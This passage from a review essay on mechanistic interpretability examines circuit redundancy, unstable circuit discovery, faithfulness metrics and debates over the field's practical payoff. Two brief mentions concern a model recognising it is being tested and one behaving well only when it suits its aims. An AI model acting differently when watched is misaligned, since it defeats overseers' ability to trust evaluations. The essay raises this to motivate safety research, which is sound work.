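An engineer who wants to change a fact or suppress a behaviour has to deal with every route by which the model can produce the output, but an explanation may cover only the route that is normally active. Such redundancy helps compression because some components can be removed. But it also means that many different selections of components to remove will work, so a selection based on an explanation may be no better than the others.

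Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how many equivalent selections there can be. In their task, a model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. For each band and a mixed control, they ran three searches on each of five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The searches used ACDC, a method that tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output, and produced 75 circuits.

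Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others, so the differences in connections alone do not show that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways. In every model above 70 million weights, the core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits. Makou and colleagues suggest that when either of two connections would work, the search keeps only one, and a small difference in the data can decide which.

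To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablation had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The main result still comes from a very simple task, with a smaller replication on verb agreement.

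Better tools could find more of the spare routes by removing components in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A model with 512 heads has 130,816 pairs of heads and about 22 million groups of three. The redundancy is a property of the model, so no such tool can remove it. Distillation may reduce it, since some students depended on fewer components than their teachers.

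### Circuits change with the data and the wording

Redundancy is one reason why two searches can produce different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this variation in three models of up to about a billion weights. It drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and found a circuit for each. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. With paraphrased prompts, the average was about 80%, although that excludes one of the three tasks.

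The settings of the circuit search could matter even more than the data. On the Greater-Than task, changing how the search averages scores and what it puts in place of an activation reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 9%. These circuits had only 10 to 33 connections, so replacing a few connections greatly changes the overlap.

Estimation error causes part of the instability. For GPT-2 Small on the recipient task, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. When edge attribution patching estimated the effect from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

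A better estimate helps. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a method called CEAP, which corrects a weakness in EAP-IG. Both methods move the input gradually from the contrasting prompt to the original and record gradients along the way:

EAP-IG = total change in activation × average gradient

CEAP = Σₖ (change in activation at step k × gradient at step k)

Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and does not change in the second, where the gradient is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient, which gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4. CEAP's result is right because the activation did not change while the gradient was 3. Across random samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's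 did, and often more.

Rewording the prompt is a harder problem. The same paper found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared prompts built from different sentence templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Since nobody can list every way of wording a task, the paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and that an intervention based on known wordings may fail on new ones. In one case, a circuit patched from one prompt to make plural verbs more likely instead made singular verbs more likely on another prompt.

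Training with sparse weights did not clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

Apart from the failed patch, the main evidence for separate mechanisms is that the circuits overlap little. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap can still perform the same computation, which weakens the conclusion somewhat. A systematic test would measure how well the circuit found with each template works on all the other templates.

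Better estimates can therefore remove some of the instability. The rest is real variation in a component's effect from one prompt to the next, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats as a possible limit in principle. This variation matters most to engineers when the model will receive inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

### Circuits that every task uses

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit belongs to its task in particular. They used six tasks, including addition, the recipient task and school science questions, and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked all the heads and MLP blocks and took the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made this list for at least half the examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on every task. Their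 measure is

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 40 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 39 on average, the gap is 1 point. The measured gap averaged 0.7 points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with RelP, another fast method. In five of the six tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing the same number and type of random components. The circuits therefore did contain important components, but these were important for nearly every task.

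A likely reason is that whole MLP blocks make up much of these circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, they are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23%.

This limits targeted repairs, because an engineer who retrains or weakens such a circuit to fix one task will probably disturb others. It may also help explain why training a circuit's components in CircuitKIT worked no better than training random ones, although that study did not test this.

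Using smaller units can make circuits more specific to a task, but less consistent across examples. When Li and Subramani used single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. In preliminary results, still finer features did not achieve both specificity and consistency either. The problem is not universal, because Zhang's circuits for single image classes repaired their own class much better than circuits from other classes did.

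Better tools may still help. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Earlier work had suggested that neurons mix unrelated concepts. thezvi considers the new result important but warns that it does not mean researchers will soon solve interpretability. It also does not show whether the model uses the same few neurons each time it performs a given task.

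### Scores that depend on how researchers measure them

The same circuit can appear to explain a model well or poorly depending on the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices in designing such a test, including what value replaces an activation and whether to disconnect whole components or single connections. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. The original test of GPT-2's recipient circuit gave a faithfulness score of 87%, but other reasonable choices can push the score above 100% or below zero.

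A circuit's score can depend on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's preference for the right name by the intact model's. Suppose the intact model favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Ratios can also become very large when the intact model hardly favours either name, so an extreme score on one prompt need not mean that the circuit is bad.

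Some disagreements about whether a component matters arise because the methods test different things. One paper studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct algorithm was known. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Patching in that connection's value from another text therefore changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, and the model fails. Three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them by the kind of ablation the methods had used.

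An engineer can largely avoid this problem by choosing a test that matches the intervention. Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy can look up to 85 percentage points better when the test keeps all of its components' outgoing connections instead of only the selected ones. They prefer the stricter test for checking explanations. But pruning whole heads leaves all the connections between the remaining heads in place, so the lenient test is closer to what an engineer needs in that case.

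### Training works on the target itself

Gradient methods start with an advantage because they work directly on the loss the engineer wants to reduce. A method based on an explanation ranks components by something else, such as faithfulness, in the hope that a good ranking also gives a low loss. Of all the sets of components of a given size, let S be the one with the lowest loss and E the one that best fits the explanation. Then, by definition,

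loss(S) ≤ loss(E)

No tool, however good, can reverse this inequality, but in practice nobody can find S. Retrieval-Aware Distillation, for example, chooses ten heads from 512, which can be done in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways. Engineers have to use a shortcut, and an explanation may provide a better one than a gradient does. Explanations are less useful when trials are few and take little compute. To find where to edit Llama-3-8B, Yang, Tang and colleagues could fine-tune each of the 160 candidate locations.

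Training also uses everything a component does, including what an explanation leaves out. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, discusses attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The participants guess that replacing such a head with code for exactly this rule would recover only 10% to 20% of its contribution. For a better-understood head in GPT-2 Small, which suppresses copying, one description recovered 77% of the contribution and a more specific one recovered 30% to 40%.

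The more sceptical participant argues that a useful explanation of a whole model might have to account for about 99% of its performance. By this estimate, losing 2% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. The other participant replies that the differences that matter may be concentrated in a few places, and that some of the unexplained loss comes from the ablation. Better tools could explain more of a model's performance, but until they do, an engineer who keeps only the parts of the model that the explanation covers will lose the remaining performance.

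### Whether the research has paid off

Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Their best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp can't fully describe a large model, whose weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far simpler model should be able to do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

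This is a strong argument against a short explanation of an entire model. It has less force against an explanation of one mechanism, such as the attention sink. That explanation fits in a paragraph and was enough to improve caching. Their list of failures is also broader than their target, since it includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes these separately from mechanistic methods.

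Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control the model. This alternative also faces strong, simple baselines. In AxBench, prompting scored far higher than steering with a difference in means, a simple method of the kind they recommend.

Orgad and colleagues blame the way the field judges its work. Researchers can publish a new interpretability method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Interpretability also has few benchmarks that a new method must beat, unlike ordinary machine learning.

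Orgad and colleagues are right that weak tests let weak methods stay in use, as the old fine-tuning baselines did in model editing. But better tests cannot make a method useful. AxBench and the fact-by-fact check of causal tracing were good tests, and both produced negative results. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives for little extra effort.

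Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. Their survey of more than 200 papers presents interpretability as a practical toolkit for improving models. However, its section on efficiency counts many plain baselines as successes of interpretability, such as ranking neurons by activation size, scoring weights by gradients, skipping layers that barely change their input and giving outlier-heavy layers more bits. Under so broad a definition, Wanda and Taylor scores would count as interpretability, and it would be impossible to compare interpretability methods with plain baselines.

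The section gives two examples of circuit discovery, one used to choose which parts of a model to train and the other to choose which attention heads keep a full cache. It reports that training selected parts often matches or beats full fine-tuning, but gives no figures and no comparison with training randomly selected parts. The survey notes that the field lacks common benchmarks for methods that locate components, and that many interventions rely on only one such method.

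### The approaches of two laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI turns out well. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail. It still does exploratory work, but sets a time limit and checks the result on a proxy task, because curiosity can lead researchers into unproductive work.

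Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already given up on a complete account. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other techniques. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said that one influence on the new approach was Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise when it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness.

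According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a greater focus on mechanistic interpretability in an April 2025 essay and was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic has also used interpretability in practice. Orgad and colleagues cite a safety audit of Claude in which the company analysed the model's internal activations.

DeepMind's team changed direction while deciding how to make models safer, so its decision is only indirect evidence about compression. But its rule of trying simple methods first is similar to including a simple baseline in a fair engineering test.

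### Understanding without a gain in performance

Some researchers think that this standard selects the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that competing black-box methods avoid, and that if everyone judges it against those methods, the work that survives will be whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity more modestly, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to practical results.

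Understanding a model can also be valuable when the model is left unchanged. Orgad and colleagues describe research that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Barez and colleagues point to safety, where ordinary behavioural tests may miss a model that behaves well only when it suits its aims. An explanation that revealed this problem would be useful even if engineers then fixed it by ordinary training.

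These arguments justify research that does not beat a baseline, but they do not show that a given explanation is correct. Orgad and colleagues value practical demonstrations partly because they help rule out artefacts of the method. The sceptic in the dialogue would let the field support methods that cannot yet compete, provided that someone eventually makes the comparison. Successful predictions, such as the confirmed one about models trained with a dedicated sink token, are another check and do not require a better model.
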